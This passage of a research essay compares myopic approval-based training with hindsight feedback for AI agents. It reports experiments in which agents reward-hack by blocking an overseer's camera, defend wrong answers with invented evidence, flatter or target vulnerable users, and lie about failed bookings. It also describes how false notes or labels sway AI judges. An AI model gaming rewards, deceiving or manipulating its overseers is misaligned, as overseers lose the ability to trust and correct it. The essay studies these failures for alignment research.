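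With $h=1$ this is essentially MONA, and when $h$ covers the whole task it becomes ordinary training. For values in between, the agent learns from real results in the short run and from the overseer's judgment after that.

In the gridworld, a longer horizon tended to make the agent better at the task but also more likely to block the camera. A longer horizon also compensated for inaccurate approval, because the agent could learn from the real reward for pushing in a box instead of relying on noisy approval of each move. Even when the approval contained large errors, the researchers could find a horizon at which the agent did well without blocking the camera.

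A horizon can be long enough for the honest task but too short for the hack only because the hack takes longer. In a modified version with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The longest safe horizon increased with the number of boxes the hack required.

The researchers found the safe horizons by trying many and counting how often the agent hacked. A developer who can't recognise the hack can't do this, and MONA is meant for that situation. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the horizon cautiously. They also warn that rewards beyond the horizon can still have an indirect influence, because they shape the agent's later actions, which affect the rewards within the horizon.

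### An overseer that has to learn

The ideal approval in the gridworld came from a perfect solution to the task, which no real overseer would have. In March 2026, Heath replaced the ideal approval with approval learned from examples.

Two simple statistical models took the agent's situation and proposed move as input. One estimated the probability that the agent would complete the task as intended, and the other estimated the probability that it would hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second, so a move with estimates of 60% and 10% would score 0.5.

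| Method | Training steps | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | About 1 million | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | About 1 million | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 1,536 | 0% | 11.9% |

The figures for ordinary training and ideal approval come from data that MONA's developers released, so they confirm the published result without repeating the training. The learned approval result is new, but it comes from a single run with less than 0.2% as much training as the original.

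Heath acknowledges that an agent that hardly ever completes the task has few chances to hack. An agent that fails to push in any box loses 0.5 points in step penalties. This agent averaged −0.363, about what one would expect if it mostly wandered until time ran out. More training could have made it competent or led it to exploit the overseer's mistakes.

The learned overseer also had help that MONA is not supposed to need, because one of its two models was trained to predict hacking from examples in which somebody had to be able to label the hacks. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about hacks that nobody can recognise.

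### Training shop assistants on simulated results

Liang and colleagues tested their proposal for ratings based on simulated results, which they call Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS).

In their main experiment, an online shop's chatbot could see the full details of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy and said which service it preferred. In one version it gave this preference straight away, and in the other it first learned whether its purchase met its requirement. The researchers trained one chatbot on each kind of preference, using 10,000 comparisons.

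The researchers measured how useful the advice was with a score called true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and an unsuitable product scores −1. A suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. In one example, a customer needed a television that could play 3D films. One suitable set cost \$1,475 and another \$1,807, so buying them would score 1 and about 0.82. A third set cost \$953, and its description did not say whether it could play 3D films. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that it could, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that the information was missing and recommended the \$1,475 set.

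Chatbots based on Llama-2-7B show the overall pattern. Those trained on immediate ratings received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their true utility was −0.71, which means customers would have been better off leaving without buying anything. Those trained with hindsight received a lower rating, 0.41, but their true utility was 0.18.

Those figures come from training in which the chatbot kept producing new answers and learning from their scores. When it learned only from a fixed set of comparisons, training on immediate ratings did less damage, with a true utility of −0.51. We would expect this from Goodhart's law, since a chatbot that can keep trying new answers has more chances to find ones that raise the rating without helping the customer.

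The simulation did not have to be very good. Replacing the large model that predicted results with the chatbot's own much smaller model lowered true utility only from 0.18 to 0.12. Experiments with restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses had similar results. Training on shopping conversations also affected how truthful a chatbot was on other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up information, a Llama-3-8B model was right 44% of the time before training, 43% after training on immediate ratings, and 50% after training with hindsight.

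### Two hundred customers

The researchers then tested two finished chatbots on 200 people, with 100 using each. Participants had a requirement to meet, asked the chatbot about the products and decided whether to buy one. Everyone rated the service from 1 to 5, then rated it again after the buyers learned whether their product met the requirement. Finally, buyers said whether they would keep or return the product.

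| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Customers rated the two chatbots about the same before the result, and chance alone could easily produce the difference of 0.05 between groups of this size. Yet one chatbot's customers tended to end up with unsuitable products and the other's with suitable ones. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, customers' first ratings had no detectable relationship with how well their purchases turned out. For the other chatbot, higher first ratings tended to go with better purchases.

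This is direct evidence that people can fail to tell good advice from bad before they see the result. It is weaker evidence about training on human feedback, because a language model supplied all the ratings used in training. The model's judgments matched those of the majority of human participants in all ten shopping scenarios used to check it. But a model that matches the majority only 80% of the time would still match all ten about one time in nine.

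Hindsight feedback also has gaps. Customers who buy nothing don't find out what the products are like, so a chatbot that wrongly puts people off buying may never face a complaint. Buyers learn only about the product they chose. Liang and colleagues describe a customer who wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at \$770 and \$950, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the \$950 model and said it was the only suitable choice. The customer bought it, found that it met the requirement and had no reason to object. In some experiments, the researchers showed raters the details of every product, which would expose the false claim, but real customers rarely have that information.

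### Why the two teams reached opposite conclusions

Each team studied a task in which the signal it argues against was faulty, so the two sets of experiments do not necessarily conflict.

| | Shop assistant | MONA's settings |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI does wrong | Misleads the customer within one conversation | Prepares early for a hack that pays off later |
| Weakness of the advance rating | The customer lacks facts that the AI knows | The score is incomplete but does not favour the hack |
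| Weakness of the result | None for the product bought, though other products stay hidden | The recorded result rewards the hack |
| Whether the AI can change the result | Only by changing what the customer buys | Yes |

In the RLHS shopping experiments, the result reveals facts that only the chatbot had, so judging the chatbot by the result is reasonable. Luck also has little effect, because whether a television plays 3D films is fixed before the customer buys it. Outcome bias would matter more if the chatbot were recommending shares or surgery, where good advice can turn out badly. The experiments did not test such cases.

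In MONA's settings, the result cannot be trusted, because running the program, simulating the loan decision or waiting for the camera only shows that the hack works. A human judge who saw the full outcome might notice the problem, but the loan experiment used the recorded reward without asking anyone whether the result was acceptable. That experiment therefore shows the danger of scoring outcomes automatically more clearly than the danger of having a careful human judge them in hindsight.

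Farquhar and colleagues cite the frozen-model experiment as an example of how hindsight feedback can fail, and so prefer to combine advance approval with scalable oversight. The shop experiment doesn't show whether that would work, because raters in the hindsight version both judged later and knew more about the product. An advance overseer with the product list could have caught the false claim about 3D films before anyone bought the television. Liang and colleagues did not test a rater who had this list but saw no result. If training on such a rater's feedback produced an equally honest chatbot, much of the benefit of hindsight would have come from the extra information rather than the later timing.

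But an overseer can't always get the missing facts in advance. Often only the AI has read the relevant files, or the overseer would need weeks to check them. Waiting for the result may then be the easiest way to discover a lie, as long as the AI can't change what the result will show.

### Tests closer to real use

None of these experiments used human approval during training. Language models scored the tests and loan summaries, calculations or statistical models supplied approval in the gridworld, and a language model played the customers. The tasks were also short. Lindner told Filan that the MONA team had started with more complex versions but did not produce a realistic demonstration, partly because the agents of the time were too weak to train well on them. He said that nobody would build a real coding agent the way the team built the one in the experiment. He expected a realistic test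 to be much easier by 2025, and agents have improved greatly since then.

Filan suggested a test of how far an agent can outdo its overseer. A Go program about as strong as a good amateur would supply the approval, and researchers would measure how much stronger than this overseer the trained program became. Go has a clear winner, so the result would not depend on anyone's opinion. The test would show how much limited foresight hurts performance, but not the danger of persuasion, because a Go move doesn't come with an argument for it.

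*Prospective Hindsight* (2026) proposes training an agent on both the result and the gap between that result and the agent's own prediction. The paper criticises training on results alone for giving the same reward to a lucky success and a confident one. Suppose one agent is 90% sure that its repair to a program will work, another is only 30% sure, and both repairs pass. Ordinary outcome training treats the two successes alike, much as a judge with strong outcome bias would. The proposed method could teach an agent to recognise its own limits, but it still relies on a trustworthy result and does not involve an overseer's approval.

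A fairer comparison of MONA and RLHS would use a task that allows both kinds of deception. For example, an agent could set up backups for a customer who can't read the settings, and write a program that checks whether the backups work. The agent could lie about the settings, which a failed recovery would reveal. It could also write a check that always passes, even if the backups are useless. Researchers could train some agents on ratings given before the check and others on ratings given after it, with and without letting the raters see the settings. They could then delete some files to see which agents' backups restore them.

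## How far an AI can raise approval without improving its plan

In the shopping experiment by Liang's team, customers gave almost the same first rating to a chatbot that misled them and to one that didn't. Similarly, an agent trained on advance approval can raise its score by making a better plan or by making the overseer think better of the same plan. Training reinforces whichever method raises the score.

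### Accidental appeal, deception and honest argument

An agent can pick up an appealing habit by accident, as the models that learned to mention goblins probably did. An agent that writes plans might similarly start adding a timetable to every plan because overseers tend to like timetables.

An agent can also learn to deceive within a single step, for example by hiding a known risk or reporting a check it never ran. Or it can argue honestly, giving true reasons in words the overseer finds convincing. Overseers want honest argument from an agent that knows more than they do, but such argument can still raise approval too far if the agent gives every true reason for a plan and few of the reasons against it.

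MONA does not prevent accidental appeal or deception, because both can happen within one step. Farquhar and colleagues accept this but argue that such hacks are often easier to detect and prevent than hacks spread over several steps. Whether they are right depends on how well overseers see through a persuasive case.

One reason for doubt comes from their comparison of training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the most resistant bacteria alive. They were warning about ordinary training, but the comparison also fits advance approval, because an overseer who marks down every exaggeration they notice teaches the agent to use the ones they miss.

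Letting the agent explain its action before the rating helps the overseer judge the action, but it also gives the agent a way to raise its rating without choosing a better one. Suppose an agent has read a thousand log files and wants to restart a server. With an explanation, the overseer can look up the log entries it mentions instead of guessing why the agent wants the restart. But the agent can also vary the several hundred words of the explanation while proposing the same action. If every attempt in training proposes the restart, the attempts differ only in their explanations, so the agent learns only how to argue for restarts.

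### Confident wording and added detail

People often take confidence as a sign of knowledge. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people approved flawed answers from language models when the answers were assertive or long. Trusting confidence makes sense if confident advisers are usually right, but an agent can write "this will fix the crash" as easily as "this will probably fix it". If the true chance is 60%, the honest wording gets less approval from any overseer who doesn't check.

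Added detail can make a forecast seem likelier, although it can never make the forecast more probable. Two events cannot happen together more often than either one happens at all:

$$P(A\text{ and }B)\le P(A)$$

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) argued that people break this rule because a combination of events can fit their picture of a situation better than one of the events alone. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes their 1982 experiment with 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The second group's average estimate was higher, according to Everyday Statistics' *The Conjunction Fallacy*. The invasion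 supplies a reason for the suspension, which makes the story easier to believe.

Each analyst saw only one of the two statements, so none of them could notice the contradiction. Overseers who rate plans one at a time are in the same position.

If a plan has five steps that must all succeed, each with an independent 90% chance, it works about 59% of the time ($0.9^5$). But an overseer who finds every step convincing may rate the plan as if its chance were close to 90%. Adding a sixth such step lowers the true figure to 53% and may make the plan look more thorough. Overseers can't simply mark down detail, though, because some details are precautions, such as backups, that make a plan more likely to succeed.

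The way overseers phrase the question may matter too. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that the conjunction fallacy and several other biases can be "made to disappear" by asking about frequencies instead of probabilities, as Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. If he is right, detail would impress overseers less when they ask how many of 100 such plans would work.

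### What models learned from people's ratings

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on human judgments makes a model more accurate or only more convincing. In one task, a model read a passage several thousand words long, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. Collecting human ratings throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers used automatic scores instead. Afterwards, 35 experienced readers and ten students who could program judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which, and they earned more for correct judgments.

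| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model trained on ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
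| Programs, with two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | Rise of 18.3 points |

The models' accuracy barely improved. The raters' error rate was 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The trained models defended wrong answers with selected or invented evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read.

Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, and the experiment can't show whether they did so on purpose. Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method that had identified deliberately sabotaged models almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance on these models.

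Each output was a single step, so MONA would not have prevented any of this. But the raters had only three minutes per question and ten per program, whereas an overseer under MONA could spend weeks on a decision. The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect would remain with a slower review.

Some raters are easier to mislead than others, and a model can learn to tell them apart. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a small chatbot trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one version, 2% of the users gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to do something harmful. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and gave them that encouragement, while behaving well with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and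 toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

In another task, the chatbot learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. As one would expect from the antibiotic comparison, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began to discourage people from making them, which the filter was worse at catching.

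Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to target than users, because the model usually has no information about who will rate it and so can learn only tactics that work on raters in general. An overseer under MONA might lack this protection. If one AI model supplies all the approval, the agent doesn't need to identify its judge, since a tactic that wins undeserved approval from that model once will probably do so again. If the agent can read overseers' comments later in the task, those comments could also reveal the overseers' preferences.

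Both experiments used models far weaker than today's, but a similar problem appeared in a released product in April 2025. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, it began to flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

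Users in a small trial liked the new version of GPT-4o. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but none named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update because of the trial, finished the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

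These users rated replies before they knew how the advice would work out, as an overseer would. But nobody had asked them to predict its effects, so a careful overseer might do better. More ratings would not have solved the problem, because many users liked replies that agreed with them. The few people who had spent a lot of time with earlier versions came closest to noticing the problem.

### How persuasive current models are

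In written conversation, AI now persuades people better than human experts do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table compares the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated.

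| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Most of the AI's lead seems to have come from how much information it gave. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters. It used fewer emphatic words and hedges than the human persuaders, but differences in such wording did not explain its lead.

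Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Listeners also hardly noticed falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

If a long explanation raised an overseer's rating by the 8.2 points by which AI beat ordinary people, it could reverse the order of two plans. Suppose one plan deserves 65 points and gets a plain explanation, while another deserves 60 and gets the long one. The worse plan would score higher, 68.2 to 65. If the agent argued equally well for both, the better plan would still score higher.

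In a field experiment a few months later, a chatbot changed people's views on universal basic income far more by arguing openly in one conversation than by arguing covertly over eight weeks. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. After eight weeks, this had changed support for a specific payment by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and a broader measure of opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which changed support by 21 points and the broader measure by 0.36 standard deviations.

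Part of the difference arose because the topic seldom came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app, 40% of the people assigned to covert persuasion never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. If those people were unaffected, the average effect on the rest was about

$$\frac{0.034}{0.60}\approx 0.057$$

standard deviations. That is still only about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so the small amount of argument must also have mattered. The chatbot's instructions were to mention basic income in passing, at most once in a relevant session.

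An overseer's situation is closer to the open conversation, because overseers always read the plan and the agent can devote its whole explanation to arguing for it. They also give their rating straight away, when persuasion is strongest. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the effect on an overseer faded over months too, training would already have used the rating.

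However, an overseer reviewing plans should have some advantages over people forming political opinions. Most political questions have no correct answer, and nobody paid the participants to find mistakes, whereas an overseer can run the code or look up a cited log entry. Wen's raters were misled even though they were paid for accuracy, but they were short of time. Knowledge helped a little in the policy conversations, where AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Even the better-informed participants were mostly not specialists.

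No study appears to have measured how far an AI can sway specialists who have a week and the means to check its claims. The political results probably overstate the danger when an overseer can verify the AI's claims, but are a better guide to it when the overseer cannot check them, as with a prediction of how customers will react to a new price.

### What sways AI judges

An AI overseer could check many more claims than a person, but irrelevant information can influence it too. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues asked eight models to score 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the models also read that the text was a revision and that an earlier version had received a certain score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight then gave lower ratings on average. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's fell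 by 0.71 points, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. The researchers tested two remedies on one model, a warning to ignore the information and step-by-step reasoning, and neither reduced the overall effect.

People have a similar weakness, called anchoring. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman that the paper recounts, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, then estimated what share of African countries belonged to the United Nations. They estimated 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. The AI judges may work somewhat differently, because in the cases that Kapetanovic and colleagues examined closely, the presence of a failing score mattered much more than its exact value. An overseer that can see a low rating from an earlier step might therefore mark down a good action at the next one.

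Checking the evidence does not fully protect an AI judge either. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four models tools to inspect files, query databases and run code before deciding whether an agent had completed a task. They then added a false note that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. On some tasks, the note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts a judge had got right without it.

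Deference to the note caused most of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals. In 67% of one judge's reversals and 75% of the other's, the judge investigated, stated the correct conclusion and then sided with the note. The effect was stronger when the note used more confident wording, from "might" to "definitely", or came from a more authoritative source. People who trust assertive answers make a similar mistake, although Brown and colleagues did not test people.

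Two of their findings are mildly reassuring for advance approval. The note had about half as much effect when it appeared among the agent's own messages, where an agent under training could most easily write. On four of the five sets of tasks, a false note more easily persuaded judges to fail good work than to pass bad work.

Authorship labels can also sway AI judges. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, had GPT-4o choose between two answers to each question. It chose the first answer 62% of the time when labels credited that answer to an expert and the other to an unknown source, and 44% when the researchers swapped the labels. It never mentioned the labels in its explanations. An overseer's stated reasons may therefore not reveal what led to the approval.

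People may be less sensitive to such labels. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, reports an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read policy messages labelled as written by an AI or a human expert. The messages changed their views by almost 10 points regardless of the label, although most participants believed it.

Newer models have lost some of these weaknesses. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested judges that compare two answers. Swapping the order of the answers changed 37% and 21% of verdicts for two models from 2024, and at most 6% for five models from 2026, beyond what repeating the question would change. Claims that most people preferred one answer, or that a famous model had written it, no longer had much effect either.

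However, an emotional tone and invented citations still affected the 2026 models' judgments. The models tended to mark answers down for citations, which may be reasonable when they are fake. They also marked down padding, whereas a flood of claims helped persuade people. An agent trained by an AI overseer may therefore learn a different style from one trained by people.

Using several AI judges might not remove these errors. Lukassen and colleagues tested typed decision models, which give a probability for each answer without writing an explanation. These models and the 2026 language models tended to change their verdicts on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.95. In four of the tests, irrelevant information moved a typical decision model's probability by more than 10 percentage points on about a fifth of the questions without changing which answer it preferred. A developer who checked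 only the verdicts would miss these shifts, but an agent whose reward was the probability would learn from them.

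## Trials of ways to make advance judgments better

Researchers have tried to improve advance judgments by changing what judges are held accountable for, training them and combining their ratings. Most of the trials used students or volunteer forecasters. Nobody in them was trying to fool the judges, so they give better evidence about accuracy than about resistance to persuasion.

### Answering for reasoning or for results

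A developer rewarding overseers has to choose between process accountability, where people must justify how they reached a judgment, and outcome accountability, where they answer only for how it turned out. MONA also puts the agent under something close to process accountability, since the agent earns approval for plans that seem sound.

Psychologists long favoured process accountability. In 1996, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which adds pressure without guidance. But they also found that people who had to justify their process used irrelevant information more often.

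The benefit seems to depend on the task. In three experiments, de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that process accountability led to better judgments than outcome accountability when the clues added up, but not when the clues interacted, as when two software settings are safe separately but crash a server together. They suggest that having to justify a judgment helps people work out how much each clue matters, but does not improve their memory for similar cases, which they rely on when clues interact. Multi-step hacks, the most dangerous kind, depend on interactions between steps, so asking overseers for reasons may help least with them.

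Even the benefit for simple tasks is uncertain. In *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga repeated part of this work and found effects about half as large, with much weaker statistical support. People's confidence was about equally well calibrated under both kinds of accountability.

Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, found no benefit from asking people to explain their judgments. In their first experiment, 144 people learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from features such as leg length. One group had to explain 20 of their 250 judgments well enough for someone else to reproduce them. They were no more accurate than people who explained nothing, but they became less confident when they had to give an explanation. Accuracy also did not improve in a second experiment, in which the effects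 of the features simply added up.

*How to improve project funding decisions* (van Rinsum, 2020) reports a more favourable result from a business task. In this eye-tracking study, people chose better projects when they focused on process rather than outcomes.

### Forecasters who answered for their reasoning

The largest trial took place in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The Good Judgment Project, a university team that won the tournament, assigned 1,850 forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months in 2014 and 2015. The forecasters could forecast up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015.

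The project measured accuracy with the Brier score,

$$B=\sum_k(p_k-o_k)^2$$

where $p_k$ is the probability a forecaster gives to option $k$, and $o_k$ is 1 if that option happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. On a yes-or-no question, someone who gives 75% to the correct answer scores 0.125, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5.

Some forecasters were accountable only for their accuracy, measured by Brier scores. Others were accountable for their process. Half of their process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from trained raters, about 11 per explanation, who judged how useful the explanation was without seeing the forecast. A hybrid group was accountable equally for accuracy and process.

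| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Share of readings after which raters changed their own forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Accuracy and process | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

Forecasters held accountable for their process wrote the most persuasive explanations but made the least accurate forecasts. They started out about as accurate as those held accountable for accuracy, then fell behind on later questions. The difference was small for individual forecasters.

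Forecasters who said they followed the project's guidelines were more accurate in every group, but rewarding people for following them did not produce the best forecasts. This looks like Goodhart's law. An agent trained on approval could similarly learn the habits of good planners without learning to plan well.

However, when raters changed their forecasts because of an explanation, the forecasts improved 85% of the time, whichever group the writer belonged to. The raters also judged only the explanations, whereas an overseer under MONA judges the plan itself. A better process score might have narrowed the gap.

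The forecasting questions produced many results, which were trustworthy because the forecasters could not influence events such as a North Korean missile test. Developers could therefore hold overseers accountable for accuracy on similar questions while still training the agent on approval. But this may not work when results depend heavily on luck. The 2017 dissertation *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* reports that accountability generally did not improve judgments on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made them worse.

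### Training, teams and averages

A short course can make forecasters somewhat more accurate. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in the Good Judgment Project's four yearly tournaments. The researchers assigned people to training at random, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to better forecasters choosing to take the course.

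Among other things, the course taught people to start from comparable cases. To forecast whether a leader will lose power, for example, they would first look up how often leaders in similar positions have lost it. An overseer rating a plan to move a company's database could start with how often such moves succeed.

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, examined why the project's methods worked. They illustrate the three parts of their model with a fair coin. Forecasters must give the probability that two tosses both come up heads, which is 25%. Someone who thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time always says 36%, which is bias. Someone who has seen the first toss says 50% after heads and 0% after tails, and those changes reflect information. Someone who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one also says 50% or 0%, but those changes are noise. In this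 example,

$$\text{noise}=\operatorname{Var}(f)-\operatorname{Cov}(f,y)$$

Here $f$ is the forecast, and $y$ is 1 if both tosses are heads and 0 otherwise. Two of the forecasters always say either 50% or 0%, and for each of them the variance of $f$ is 0.0625. For the one who saw the first toss, the covariance of $f$ and $y$ is also 0.0625, so the noise is zero. For the one who saw the unrelated toss, the covariance is zero, so all the variation is noise.

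Satopää and colleagues found that training, teamwork and identifying the best forecasters all worked mainly by reducing noise, even though the training was meant to reduce bias. According to an early account by Satopää that Commoncog quotes, only teamwork reduced bias. Team members shared information and discussed one another's reasons.

If training mostly removes noise, it should add little once many forecasts are averaged. A comparison from the tournament's fourth year fits this. The average forecast of trained people held accountable for accuracy had a Brier score of 0.28, compared with 0.27 for untrained people, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

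These methods would therefore make approval more consistent, but an overseer's liking for confident plans could survive them.

More complex ways of combining forecasts may do better than simple averaging. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues report in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and Bayesian methods also reduce bias and extract more information. *Forecasting Tournaments* credits the Good Judgment Project's win over the simple crowd average to a combination of training, teams, markets, elite groups of "superforecasters" and better algorithms for combining forecasts.

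Overseers may gain less than these forecasters did, because the forecasters could revise their estimates as news came in. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) lists frequent updating among the main predictors of accuracy, but an overseer under MONA must settle on a rating before the action has visible effects.

Guidance that helps beginners can hinder experts. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) describes an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. Junior doctors did better if they first read a list of the visible signs, but experienced doctors did worse, apparently because the list disrupted their usual way of picking out the important signs. A checklist for reviewing an AI's plans could likewise help new reviewers and hinder experienced ones.

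### Thinking of other ways things could have gone

An overseer who learns from past results also has to resist hindsight bias. The usual remedy is to ask people why things could have turned out differently. Arkes and colleagues tried this in 1988 with 194 neuropsychologists, who read a case history with three possible diagnoses. Those who knew the correct diagnosis were less likely to show hindsight bias if they first wrote down a reason each diagnosis might be correct.

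Asking people for too many alternatives can increase hindsight bias. In 2002, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker had people list ways the war between the British and the Gurkhas, which Fischhoff had used in his experiments, could have ended differently. Those who had to list ten showed more hindsight bias than those who had to list two, probably because struggling to think of ten made the real ending seem inevitable.

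Overseers would need this technique mainly for old cases in which nobody recorded a forecast.

### Asking a language model for several estimates

People can sometimes improve an estimate by making a second one and averaging the two. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested a similar technique on language models. The model gave five probabilities in a single answer, each with a weight for how likely it was to be right, and Jhang took the weighted average.

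In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol estimated how likely a keen birdwatcher was to be a long-haul truck driver who belonged to a birdwatching club. Its direct estimate was 2%. When asked for five estimates, it gave values from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. It gave all five in one answer, where each could influence the next, so averaging them could not remove an error they shared.

Jhang planned 45 tests of several models' susceptibility to biases such as anchoring, hindsight and neglect of base rates. Eleven confirmed the predicted direction, but only one effect was large enough to matter by the standard Jhang had set in advance, and it was harmful. The model gpt-oss-120b had read that an event had happened, so it should have given the event a probability of 100%, but asking it for five estimates moved its answers further from 100%.

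A follow-up experiment measured the effect of asking the model for weights separately from the effect of using them in the average. Asking for weights increased three measures of error by 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points. Using the weights instead of a plain average on the same estimates changed the errors by less than 0.1 points.

A short worked calculation brought errors close to the minimum on problems with a known correct probability. But Jhang warns that a model can do the arithmetic almost perfectly and still be swayed by context. An overseer model that calculates odds correctly could still approve a plan too readily because of how the agent presents it.

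### Learning from results without learning to approve hacks

None of these methods replaces learning from results. Larrick and Feiler report that people who are 90% confident in a prediction are typically right only about 70% of the time. Like Kahneman and Klein, they consider prompt feedback essential, and they say expertise usually takes thousands of hours of practice.

The most relevant feedback for an overseer would come from the agent being trained, but the overseer can also learn from it to approve hacks, such as trivial tests with high pass rates. This can happen by accident, or an agent with its own aims might cause it on purpose.

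One way to reduce this risk is to let overseers learn only from cases the agent did not produce. They could practise on programs written by human developers, check the results with reliable tests, and then rate the agent's plans without learning how those plans turn out. The agent's actions then cannot shape the overseers' judgment. But if some practice cases come from other AI models and contain undetected hacks, overseers could still learn to approve similar ones.

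The drawback of this design is that the agent's plans may not resemble the practice cases. In the study by Si's team, reviewers with experience of human research expected too much of AI ideas, and this problem would probably get worse as agents found new strategies. Wen, Si and colleagues tested part of the design by training their predictor on other people's published research, and it did somewhat better than chance on unpublished projects. Nobody appears to have trained an agent on such a predictor's approval and measured the results.

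Alternatively, developers could update the overseer only between training runs. Nothing the agent did in a run could then change the overseer's approval during that run, but hacks could still influence the next one.

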